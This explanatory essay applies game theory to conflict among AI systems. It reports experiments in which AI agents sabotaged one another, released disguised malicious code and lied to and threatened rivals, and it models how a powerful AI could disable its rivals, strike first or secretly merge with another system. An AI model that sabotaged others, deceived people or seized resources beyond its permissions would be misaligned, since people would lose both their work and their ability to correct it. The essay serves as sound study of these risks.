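The hostile actions became more aggressive over time. Agents cut off one another's access, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and released malicious code that copied itself. Some disguised this code as a harmless tool or as the work of another agent. In one run, a Mythos Preview agent considered taking away the others' access. It recognised that this would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but worried that the alternative was an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

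Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up, which Anthropic calls passivity. A run counted as a truce only if every agent agreed to it, and the remaining runs never reached a settlement.

Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually reached a settlement within two hours. With Mythos 5, the newest of them, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these an agent first locked the others out before later letting them back in. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly.

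In many of the successful truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They wrote one another apologies, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had behaved badly while its peers had acted with integrity.

Some of the Mythos 5 truces were less reassuring. The agents agreed to build the program in each language, compare the versions' performance and keep the winner. In one case, the Rust agent reasoned privately that Rust would probably win and that it should not be seen choosing measures that favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that this settled the conflict but left two of the three users without what they had asked for.

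### Whether the agents faced a security dilemma

The agents started with no hostile aims but misread one another's motives. Each took steps to protect its work, and the others interpreted those steps as attacks. In these respects, their situation resembles a security dilemma.

However, their goals did conflict. The program could not end up in three languages, so an agent that cared only about its own task would have wanted the others to stop even if it had understood them perfectly. This swaps the 4 and the 3 in the first table, which turns the Stag Hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Striking a restrained rival is now worth 4, because the agent can finish its task, while mutual restraint is worth 3. Attacking is then worth 2 + 2p and holding back only 3p. Attacking is better for every possible value of p, so no amount of trust would produce restraint.

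Whether the agents faced a security dilemma depends on how literally they took their instructions. A human programmer who found two colleagues rewriting the same program would probably ask the manager which language to use, because the manager presumably wants one working program more than a fight over three. If the agents cared about that broader aim, mutual restraint was best for all of them, and the security dilemma explains why they failed to reach it. Anthropic thinks that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating partly because they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals. The truces support this reading, since many agents stopped fighting once they understood why the others were there, but they don't settle the matter, because an agent might also accept a truce if it expected to lose.

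A cleaner test of the security dilemma would give the agents compatible tasks that interfere by accident, such as two repairs that each require restarting the same server. If they still escalated, fear and misunderstanding would be a better explanation than conflicting assignments. Telling some agents about the others from the start would show how much of the fighting came from surprise.

The experiment is also relevant to which AI systems count as separate actors. All three agents in each run had the same weights but still fought. Their different assignments mattered more than their shared origin. *The Pando Problem* compares conflict between copies to fencing against yourself, but these agents did not know at first that the others were copies.

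The experiment provides little evidence of how often such fights happen in ordinary use, because the researchers gave the agents incompatible tasks and enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. *The Agents Called a Truce* notes that these two conditions seldom occur together in normal work, and that the researchers tested only Claude models and released no formal paper or code. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, so the problem is not purely artificial.

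Training AI agents to protect themselves might also make them more aggressive. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic blamed this training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of Opus 4.8's training. Because it removed both at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the aggression came from learning to resist others. Anderson also warns that agents which hold firmly to their goals to avoid being exploited may become harder for people to correct.

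### Making attackers afraid of getting caught

The security specialist David Bianco has described an "attacker's dilemma", in which an intruder must stay hidden through every step of an attack but the defender has to notice only one. This reverses what people in computer security often say, that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. If each step independently has a 10% chance of being discovered, an attack with 20 steps has an 88% chance of being discovered. Bigger attacks usually involve more steps and more damage, so they should be harder to hide.

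Some writers think deterrence could keep the peace among many AI systems without any single authority over them. An attack makes sense only if the expected gain exceeds the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. If every system watches the others, and enough of them are ready to punish an attacker, restraint can be in each system's interest.

Suppose, with the payoffs in the first table, that other systems impose a loss of 2 on anyone they catch striking a restrained rival, and that they catch half of such attackers. The average payoff from such a strike falls from 3 to 2, and the threshold for restraint falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Even if they catch every attacker, the threshold falls only to 2/5, because punishment doesn't compensate the victim, who still gets 0. The larger effect may be on p, since a system can be more confident that its rival will hold back if it knows the rival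 expects to be punished for striking.

But it is often hard to tell who launched an attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a defender that faces several possible attackers and receives unreliable evidence about them. The defender wants to retaliate only against the guilty party, but it can miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker or see an attack where there was none.

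When attacks are hard to trace, one aggressive attacker emboldens the rest. Suppose a defender has two rivals that are equally likely to attack, and the evidence after an attack doesn't favour either. The defender should put a 50% chance on each. If one rival becomes three times as likely to attack as the other, those chances become 75% and 25%. The less aggressive rival can then attack with less fear of retaliation. So a single reckless AI system could weaken deterrence against all of them, even if the others had no contact with it.

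An attacker can also deliberately shift the blame. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers have the most reason to imitate rivals that are already aggressive or whose attacks are easy to identify. Agents in Anthropic's experiment did something similar when they disguised hostile code as another agent's work.

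Better detection helps deter attacks when it reveals more of them without making the attackers harder to identify, or when it reduces false alarms. But Baliga and colleagues show that deterrence can weaken if the additional attacks detected are hard to trace, or if the defender seeks too much certainty about who is guilty. A defender can do better by committing in advance to a retaliation policy, but the best policy may be to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

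AI systems may also be harder to punish than states. A copy that will run for only an hour has little to lose. Anthropic points out that agents currently have no reputation at stake and no colleagues who remember them, and that people can copy or repurpose them at will. Punishing the company that runs the agents might work better, if the company can control them. A system that could disable everyone able to punish it, or hide copies beyond their reach, would have little reason to fear punishment.

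Large human conspiracies are often discovered because one member talks. A thousand copies of a model that share a goal may have no such member, so an attack that requires many participants might be easier for them to keep secret.

An agent can also detect interference without understanding it. The agents in the turf war readily noticed that something was undoing their work, but they mistook it for sabotage. More sensitive detection would only have given them more occasions to retaliate.

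## Why rival AI systems might fight rather than settle

Two AI systems that fear each other could still try to make a deal. A fight would destroy some of what they both want, so they should be able to agree on a division that leaves each better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states don't always reach such a deal. Anarchy explains why states can use force, but not why they would choose a destructive fight over a bargain. Fearon also doubts that the Stag Hunt would trap two rational states for long, since they could talk.

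### The range of possible deals

Suppose systems A and B both want the computing power in a group of data centres, and all of it is worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Both do better with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7, such as 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. In general, if A wins with probability p and the two sides' losses from fighting are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, both do better with any split that gives A between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>.

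The range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so smaller losses leave less room for agreement. If each side would lose only 0.02 by fighting, A's share would have to fall between 0.58 and 0.62, and a small misjudgement could ruin the talks. Safe backups can make AI systems less afraid of each other, but they may also reduce the losses from fighting.

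The model assumes that the two sides don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes are hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would take it. But Fearon thinks states can usually add money or other issues to the deal, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done with construction contracts. The agents in Anthropic's turf war settled their dispute in a similar way, by agreeing to keep whichever version of the program performed best.

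### Hidden strength and the motive to bluff

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A won't accept less than 0.5 and B won't accept less than 0.6, which together is more than there is to share. The estimates can't both be right. If the two sides pooled what they knew, they should reach the same estimate and find a deal, so Fearon asks what stops them from sharing that information.

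Rivals might fail to settle partly because each side wants a good deal. A weak state can get better terms by claiming to be strong, so its rivals have little reason to believe such claims from anyone. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German government had already told its ambassador in London to expect some bluster from St Petersburg. A state can make its threats more believable by mobilising troops, because a state that was bluffing might not dare to do so, but mobilising also makes war more likely.

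Revealing a military advantage can also destroy it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia was almost certain it could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a plan based on it. To convince Russia of its strength, Japan would have had to explain the plan, making it less likely to work.

AI systems could easily be in Japan's position. Much of a system's strength in a cyber conflict might come from knowing about flaws in its rival's software that the rival hasn't found. Once the system proves it knows about them, the rival can fix them.

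Uncertainty about a rival's costs can cause a war even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, and A would win a war with probability 0.6 but doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. B will let A have 0.7 in either case, but will let it have 0.9 only if B's costs are high. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that they are, and war is worth 0.5 to A after its own costs, demanding 0.9 gives A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. That is more than the 0.7 it could get safely, so A accepts a 40% risk of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say the same if they were high.

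### When the balance of power is about to shift

Two sides with no secrets can still fight because of a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both but one side can't be trusted to keep it later. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 and war would lose each side 0.1. A's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will fall to 0.3 once B finishes training a better model. If A strikes now, war is worth 0.5 to it. If it waits, it can get at most 0.4, because B would rather fight than concede more. B would be willing to promise A 0.55 permanently, but once stronger, B would have reason to demand a new deal, and nobody could make it honour the old one. In this simple case, A gains by striking now whenever the fall in its chance of winning (here 0.3) is greater than the two sides' combined losses from war (here 0.2).

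A might fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. Neither side has to misunderstand the other, which makes this different from the security dilemma.

B can try to compensate A in advance. Suppose the data centres produce the same income every year, and a war costs each side a tenth of all the income still to come. If the data centres will last two more years, fighting now is worth one year's income to A. B could instead offer A all of the first year's income and 0.4 of the second year's, or 1.4 years' income in total, and A should accept. If the data centres will last ten years, fighting now is worth five years' income to A, but B's best offer is all of the first year's income and 0.4 of each of the next nine years', or 4.6 years' income in total. AI systems with short-term goals should therefore be easier to buy off than systems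 that plan for decades.

B could also give up some of its new strength, but such concessions can lead to further demands. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Similarly, an AI system that hands over a tenth of its chips to keep the peace helps its rival train a stronger model, which can then demand another tenth.

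A large advantage from striking first can also rule out a deal. If A would win with probability 0.75 by attacking first but only 0.45 if B attacked first, A needs at least 0.65 of the prize to hold back and B needs at least 0.45. Together that is 1.10, again more than the whole prize. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself, because the European leaders who believed in such an advantage in 1914 had been at peace with the same weapons until that summer. More often, it narrows the range of possible deals and makes other problems harder to solve.

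These mechanisms don't predict when a war will start. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. States nearly always have secrets and can rarely bind their successors, yet most are at peace most of the time.

### From war with humans to war among AI systems

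Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly equal power, and finds a significant chance of war. The main reasons are that AI capabilities are hard to measure, that power could shift quickly, and that the two sides would struggle to agree on limits once a war had started. Not all of these reasons would apply to a conflict between two AI systems.

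A multiple-choice test score is weak evidence of who would win a war, and there has been no war against AI to provide better evidence. Goldstein adds that AI systems and humans may analyse evidence differently, and that humans may be too confident to bargain with something they regard as a tool. Two AI systems would also lack past wars to learn from. But they would be vulnerable to similar attacks and might reason in similar ways, especially if they were copies of one model, so they should disagree less about who would win than an AI system and a human would. They would still have reasons to hide what they knew from each other.

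The argument about power shifts carries over best to rival AI systems. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain on humans as developers use more data and computing power, perhaps in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster still once AI systems improve themselves. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because when power shifts gradually the two sides can keep adjusting their deal. Between AI systems, only relative changes matter. If A and B improve equally, each side's odds of winning may stay the same, but they could change suddenly if B's developer finishes a much better model first. However, while humans may have no hope of catching up with ever more capable AI, an AI system that is about to fall behind might expect its own next version to catch up, and would then have less reason to strike.

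Goldstein also points to two disputes in which any compromise would shift power: whether AI systems may improve themselves, and whether people may keep an off switch. Rival AI systems could easily quarrel over self-improvement, but the off switch is mainly a matter between a system and its owner.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes a similar argument about war between states rather than between AI systems. It argues that a state might attack a rival before the rival develops superintelligence.

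Once a war has begun, both sides may want to limit it but be unable to discuss how. They then need a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that stands out to everyone, such as stopping at a coastline. Goldstein treats this as another Stag Hunt, in which each side will show restraint only if it expects the same from its enemy. Human enemies can spare each other's cities, civilians and prisoners. An AI system may have none of these, so humans might have nothing comparable to spare in return for their own safety.

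Two AI systems would have more to trade. Each could leave the other's backups alone, for example, and retaliate in kind if the other broke the rule. But such limits might not protect people, because data centres can be inside cities and neither system would necessarily care about the people living nearby.

### Programs that can read each other

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how many superintelligent systems would survive a conflict, and they assume that bargaining fails. That may be too pessimistic, because software has options that states lack. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that an AI system could let its rivals inspect a copy of it to check what it has committed to.

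*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the simplest version of this idea. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma submit programs, which can read each other before choosing a move. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Normally, both defect. But suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else will face a defector and get at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so cooperation is stable, even though the game is played only once and no court enforces the result.

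This kind of cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program would make both defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. The obvious way of having each program simulate the other doesn't work either, because each would endlessly simulate the other simulating it.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem likely to get stuck, with each waiting for proof about the other. In fact they cooperate:

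1. Call the programs F1 and F2. Their code guarantees that if there is a proof that F1 cooperates, F2 will cooperate, and the other way round.
2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will cooperate. The logic that the programs use can prove this from their code.
3. A result called Löb's theorem says that if such a logic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.
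4. Applied to the statement "both cooperate", the theorem means that there is a proof that both cooperate.
5. Each FairBot searches for a proof, finds it and cooperates.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. If their logic proves only true statements, they never cooperate with a program that defects against them, so they can't be exploited. They also cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste, since that program would cooperate even if they defected. Their PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

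*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that can simulate its opponent without the two simulating each other forever. With a small probability it simply cooperates, and otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the move it predicts. If that probability is 5%, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after about 20 steps on average.

Language models can already play games of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 strategy programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tested, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled the names in the code. They also had agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other and revise them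 after reading the opponent's last program. Agents instructed to deceive wrote programs with feints but did not score much better than their opponents.

### From short programs to real AI systems

Barasz and colleagues themselves describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as artificial. A system that receives a copy of its rival can't easily tell whether the copy is genuine, or whether the rival has other versions that will start running later. A trusted third party could host both systems and certify what is running, but they would then depend on something much like the central authority that anarchy lacks.

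Unlike FairBot, large neural networks also can't be read like ordinary code, so there is no known way to prove that one will keep a promise in every situation. A rival could test a copy, but the copy might recognise the test and behave well only there. The games that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied suggest a way around this, since an unreadable model can write a short, readable program to act for it. But the program has to be in control to bind the model, for example by holding the only keys to the disputed servers. If the model can still attack in some other way, reading the program gives its rival little protection.

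Inspection can also expose weaknesses, because a rival that can search a copy for hostile intentions can also search it for ways to hack the original. Clifton suggests that each side could make a copy of itself, let the copies inspect each other, and allow them to send back only what the deal requires. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton) develops the related idea of revealing a secret only if the other side commits to a particular agreement. In 1904 this would have meant letting Russian officers read Japan's war plan and then forget everything except the odds. People can't forget on demand, but the two sides could delete the AI copies once they had reported the odds. Clifton argues that if AI systems could reliably make such conditional disclosures and commitments, a deal that avoids the waste of war would always be available, although the two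 sides might still fail to agree on it.

AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they develop the abilities needed to settle, such as inspecting one another or designing successors that are easier to inspect. A system that spent months making itself more transparent could also fall behind a rival that didn't. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that systems that can't make binding agreements will keep losing resources to arms races even if they never fight.

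### Choosing a deal and merging goals

Even with perfect transparency, A and B could still disagree about which deal to choose. Cooperation is the obvious goal in a prisoner's dilemma, but in the data-centre example A would like a share of 0.7 and B would like A to get only 0.5. Barasz and colleagues leave this kind of bargaining as an open problem. Each side may try to win by committing itself first. If A commits to fight unless it gets at least 0.65, and B simultaneously commits to fight unless A accepts 0.55 or less, they will go to war even though both can prove they are telling the truth. Clifton warns that being better at making commitments could increase this risk.

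One proposed safeguard is to agree, before bargaining starts, on a way to limit the damage if it fails. Researchers call this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves no side worse off. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a version in which no agent does worse than if it had given in completely. This could make failed bargaining much less harmful, but the result depends on assumptions that the researchers still want to relax or understand better.

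A system's preferences can also narrow the range of deals. Suppose A is spiteful and counts half of B's war costs as a benefit. The net cost of war to A falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so A will no longer accept less than 0.55. Spite would remove the range altogether only in extreme cases.

The most ambitious way to settle is to merge. Two AI systems, A and B, could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, and then give it everything they control. This is sometimes called a value handshake. The successor might, for example, devote 55% of the computing power to A's goals and 45% to B's. A would no longer have to worry about growing weaker, because after the handover B would have no power left to demand a better deal.

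But both systems would have to verify the successor's goals, which is difficult when even developers can't reliably determine the goals of the models they train. Each would also have to be sure that the other had not hidden a copy of itself or kept some chips in reserve. And since most AI systems run on servers they don't own, they would need the owners' permission to merge or have to merge secretly.

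## Whether the first powerful AI system could disable its rivals

AI systems can behave like rival states only if several powerful ones exist at the same time. The first very capable system might disable the others before they could protect themselves, leaving a unipolar world in which no rival could balance against it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine how likely this is in *The Polarity Problem*. They consider only systems that plan strategically, seek power and would improve themselves if they could, so they assume the kind of power-seeking that Thorstad doubts.

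Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer if several systems survived. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If only one survives, there is a 90% chance that it doesn't share them. If a hundred survive, about ten probably do, and people would have some powerful allies. But this assumes that the chances are independent. If every developer used the same flawed training method, all hundred systems could fail to share human values. They also accept that people could become casualties of a long war between AI systems.

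### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

Their model has four parameters, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (T) runs from when a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (L) runs from the start of the first system's takeoff to the start of the second's.
- Attack time (A) is how long a system needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
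- Defence time (D) is how long a system needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack permanently disables any system that has not finished its defence. Call the first system the leader and the second the laggard. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, its attack comes at T + A. The laggard starts later by L, so its defence is ready at L + T + D. The leader wins if

T + A < L + T + D.

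Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it drops out, and the leader wins if A < L + D.

For example, suppose an attack takes 20 days, a defence takes 10 and the lag is 15. If takeoff lasts 30 days, the leader attacks on day 50 and the laggard's defence would be ready on day 55. If takeoff lasts 300 days, the dates are day 320 and day 325, so the leader still wins by five days. To survive, the laggard has to prepare its defence in less time than the attack takes, and the difference has to be greater than the lag.

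Nobody knows these times, but a rough idea of their order can be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. That person might assign these probabilities:

| Longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
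| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader strikes before the laggard has finished takeoff. If the defence time is longer than the attack time, the laggard would lose even with no lag. These cases together have a probability of 0.92, which is the lowest probability of a single survivor that fits the person's beliefs. When the attack time is the longest of the three, the leader wins only if it is shorter than the lag and defence time combined. An attack of 80 days succeeds against a lag of 60 and a defence of 30, but not against a lag of 40 and a defence of 30.

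The 0.92 illustrates the method and is not a forecast. Different guesses can reverse the result. In another example, each time is uncertain and follows a bell curve. With averages of 15 for the lag, 30 for the attack time and 3 for the defence time, and standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1, the chance of a single survivor is only about 0.3%. Raising the average lag to 27 increases that chance to 50%.

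### What could change the three times

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect both the lag and the defence time to be longer than the attack time. They base their expectation of slow defence on cybersecurity research, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little but defenders may gain it when both invest a lot.

Suppose a system's software has 20 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same independent chance of finding each one. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed. If the chance is 5%, the attacker gets in 62% of the time. At 50% it almost always gets in, but at 99% it succeeds only 18% of the time, because the defender has found nearly all the flaws. Engineers could therefore give a new system a head start by finding and fixing most of its flaws before takeoff.

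The lag between the first powerful AI system and its nearest rival depends partly on how many developers are competing, and is shorter when there are more of them. It would be longer if AI abilities improved in sudden jumps that one developer made well before the next developer did.

Cutting the resources available to AI systems could also help the laggard. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the laggard is 51 days behind. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes on day 100 and the defence is ready on day 101, one day too late. If scarcer resources make attack and defence each take 1.5 times as long but don't change the lag, the attack comes on day 150 and the defence is ready on day 126 (75 + 51), so both systems survive.

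This works only because attacking originally took longer than defending, so the same proportional delay adds more days to the attack. If attacking took 50 days and defending 100, the cut would widen the leader's margin. The example also assumes a constant lag, but a chip shortage might delay the second developer too. If the lag also grew by half, to 76.5 days, the defence would be ready on day 151.5, and the leader would win again.

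### Eight assumptions

The simple model makes eight assumptions:

1. The first system can only attack or pursue its other goals, and the second can only defend or pursue its other goals.
2. The first attacks and the second defends as soon as it can.
3. Both know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two systems.
5. An attack always succeeds against a system without a finished defence and always fails against a system with one.
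6. There is only one round.
7. Each system chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
8. The systems can't avoid conflict by making a deal.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then relax the first four assumptions. They also assume that both systems have the same takeoff, attack and defence times, which may be unrealistic. For example, a system trained to respect human interests might be slower than one without such limits.

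### Deciding whether to attack

Suppose each system weighs its chance of success against what it stands to gain or lose. If the leading system values disabling its rival at 10, leaving it alone at 6 and a failed attack at 2, attacking is better when the chance of success is above 50%. At 92%, an attack is worth 0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × 2 = 9.36 on average. But if failure would bring retaliation so severe that the leader values a failed attack at −50, the same attack is worth only 5.2, less than the 6 from leaving the rival alone, and the leader should hold back.

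Reducing the value of victory has a similar effect. Developers might design a system to care mostly about the near future, when sharing the world with a rival may make little difference to what the system can achieve. But if a failed attack is no worse than leaving the rival alone, any chance of success is enough reason to attack.

The laggard's choice is easier. Defending uses some resources, but being disabled ruins all its plans, so the laggard should usually defend if it has even a small chance of completing its defenses in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack and laggards will almost always defend, unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty.

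They also suggest keeping the leader uncertain about its rival's capabilities, which would make it less confident of winning. This is compatible with Fearon's view that secrets can cause wars by preventing deals, because deals are already impossible in this model. If the systems could make a deal, the same secrecy might make them more likely to fight.

### Letting each system choose its role

Next, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let either system attack, defend or pursue its other goals. The laggard can attack at L + T + A and the leader can finish a defence at T + D, so the laggard's attack beats that defence only if L + A < D. In the example with an attack time of 100 days, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the laggard would attack on day 151, but the leader could have finished its defence on day 50. A laggard that chose to attack would also have no defence if the leader attacked first.

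Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leading AI system to attack rather than defend, because they think a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. That is doubtful if a failed attack can provoke heavy retaliation. A leader that valued a failed attack at −50 would have good reason to defend or to continue its other work.

### When a system doesn't know whether it leads

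A system that is unsure whether it leads has more reason to defend itself. If it is behind, its attack is less likely to work, and its rival may strike first.

Suppose a system values being the only survivor at 10, surviving alongside its rival at 9 and being disabled at 0. It thinks the rival is equally likely to attack or defend. If the rival is behind and defends, the system's attack has a 70% chance of success. If the rival is ahead and attacks, the system's defence has a 30% chance of being ready in time. A system that is ahead can always defend itself in time. The average payoffs are then:

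| | It is ahead | It is behind |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks | 9.85 | 4.5 |
| It defends | 9 | 5.85 |

A system that knows it is ahead should attack. If it thinks it has an even chance of being ahead, it should defend, because defending is worth about 7.4 and attacking about 7.2. It should attack only if it is more than about 61% confident that it is ahead.

But a system that is unsure whether it leads might still attack. If it values surviving alongside its rival at 6 instead of 9, it should attack when it thinks there is more than a 21% chance that it leads.

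### More than two systems

To be the only survivor, a system has to disable every rival. If it has a 92% chance of disabling each one, and the attempts are independent, it has a 66% chance of disabling all of five rivals and a 43% chance of disabling all of ten. If the rivals run the same software, the attempts are not independent, because one flaw might let the attacker into all of them. For this reason, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a varied group of AI systems would be harder to defeat.

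Attacking many rivals also takes longer. Suppose the attack time is again 100 days and the defence time 50 days, but there are two laggards, both 51 days behind. If the leader attacks them one after the other, it disables the first on day 100. The second has its defence ready on day 101, and the leader could not disable it until day 200.

A defender doesn't have to repeat its work in this way, because in the model a finished defence protects against every attacker. More possible attackers also give it more reason to defend. If each of ten other systems has an independent 10% chance of attacking, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. This holds even if each system defends only itself, and an alliance against the leader could add protection.

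Having more AI systems does not necessarily make people safer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that having many AI projects makes it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking systems, and harder to find and disable any that exist. Variety among the systems could also make it harder to align them all with human interests using the same methods. They are more confident that it would help to make failed attacks worse for the attacker and to keep systems unsure which of them is ahead.

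### Would one attack settle it?

Software can be copied, so the assumption that an attack either fails completely or disables the victim forever is doubtful. A leader might take over a rival's main data centre but miss a backup that somebody later restarts. If disabling a rival means finding every backup, the attack could take much longer than the break-in.

A more realistic model could give each side a probability of winning. In one common version, used in the economics of conflict, the leader's chance is

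C<sub>1</sub><sup>m</sup> / (C<sub>1</sub><sup>m</sup> + C<sub>2</sub><sup>m</sup>),

where C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> are the computing power that the leader and laggard put into the conflict, and m is how much an advantage counts. With twice its rival's computing power, the leader has a 67% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 89% chance if m is 3.

Takeoff could matter if the stronger system is more likely to win. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined two projects that each need a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with one starting six months before the other. People do most of the work for the first nine months, followed by a fast three-month stage in which the AI improves mainly through its own efforts. The first project reaches superintelligence three months before the second enters the fast stage. Under that assumption, the gap could be decisive,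 though it makes no difference in the simple model, which compares only times.

A single round is also unrealistic, because a leader that fails once might try again. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is 89%. But a rival that survives the first attempt can retaliate, which gives the leader a reason for restraint that the simple model leaves out.

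Defences also need constant upkeep, because new flaws keep turning up and even fixing an old one can help an attacker. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, worked backwards from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users, who were still exposed. The model found ways to attack six recent releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

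Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the assumption that no deal is possible by citing Fearon's two obstacles, hidden information and promises that nobody can enforce. They add that if capability grows at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning stays the same or improves, so concessions would only make a later attack more attractive.

The claim about linear growth holds if the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two systems' capabilities, but not if it depends on their ratio, as in the formula above. Suppose each system gains one unit of capability a month and the leader is a month ahead. In its second month the leader is twice as capable as its rival, but by its tenth it is only 11% more capable. If m is 1, the leader's chance of winning falls from 67% to 53% over that time. So the rival might gain from delaying a conflict, though a leader that saw its advantage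 shrinking would have a reason to attack early.

The systems might also make a deal if they could verify each other's promises or profit from trade. More of them might then survive, even if the leader could win a war.

### How far apart AI models are now

The most recent figures on how far some AI models trail others compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each leading open model's lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score on a combined index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

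These gaps also depend on when companies release their models. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that.

The gap seems to be larger in cybersecurity, which is closer to what the model is about. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM 5.3, the best open model on the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

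The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average gap of four months in general ability in early 2026, but about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture.

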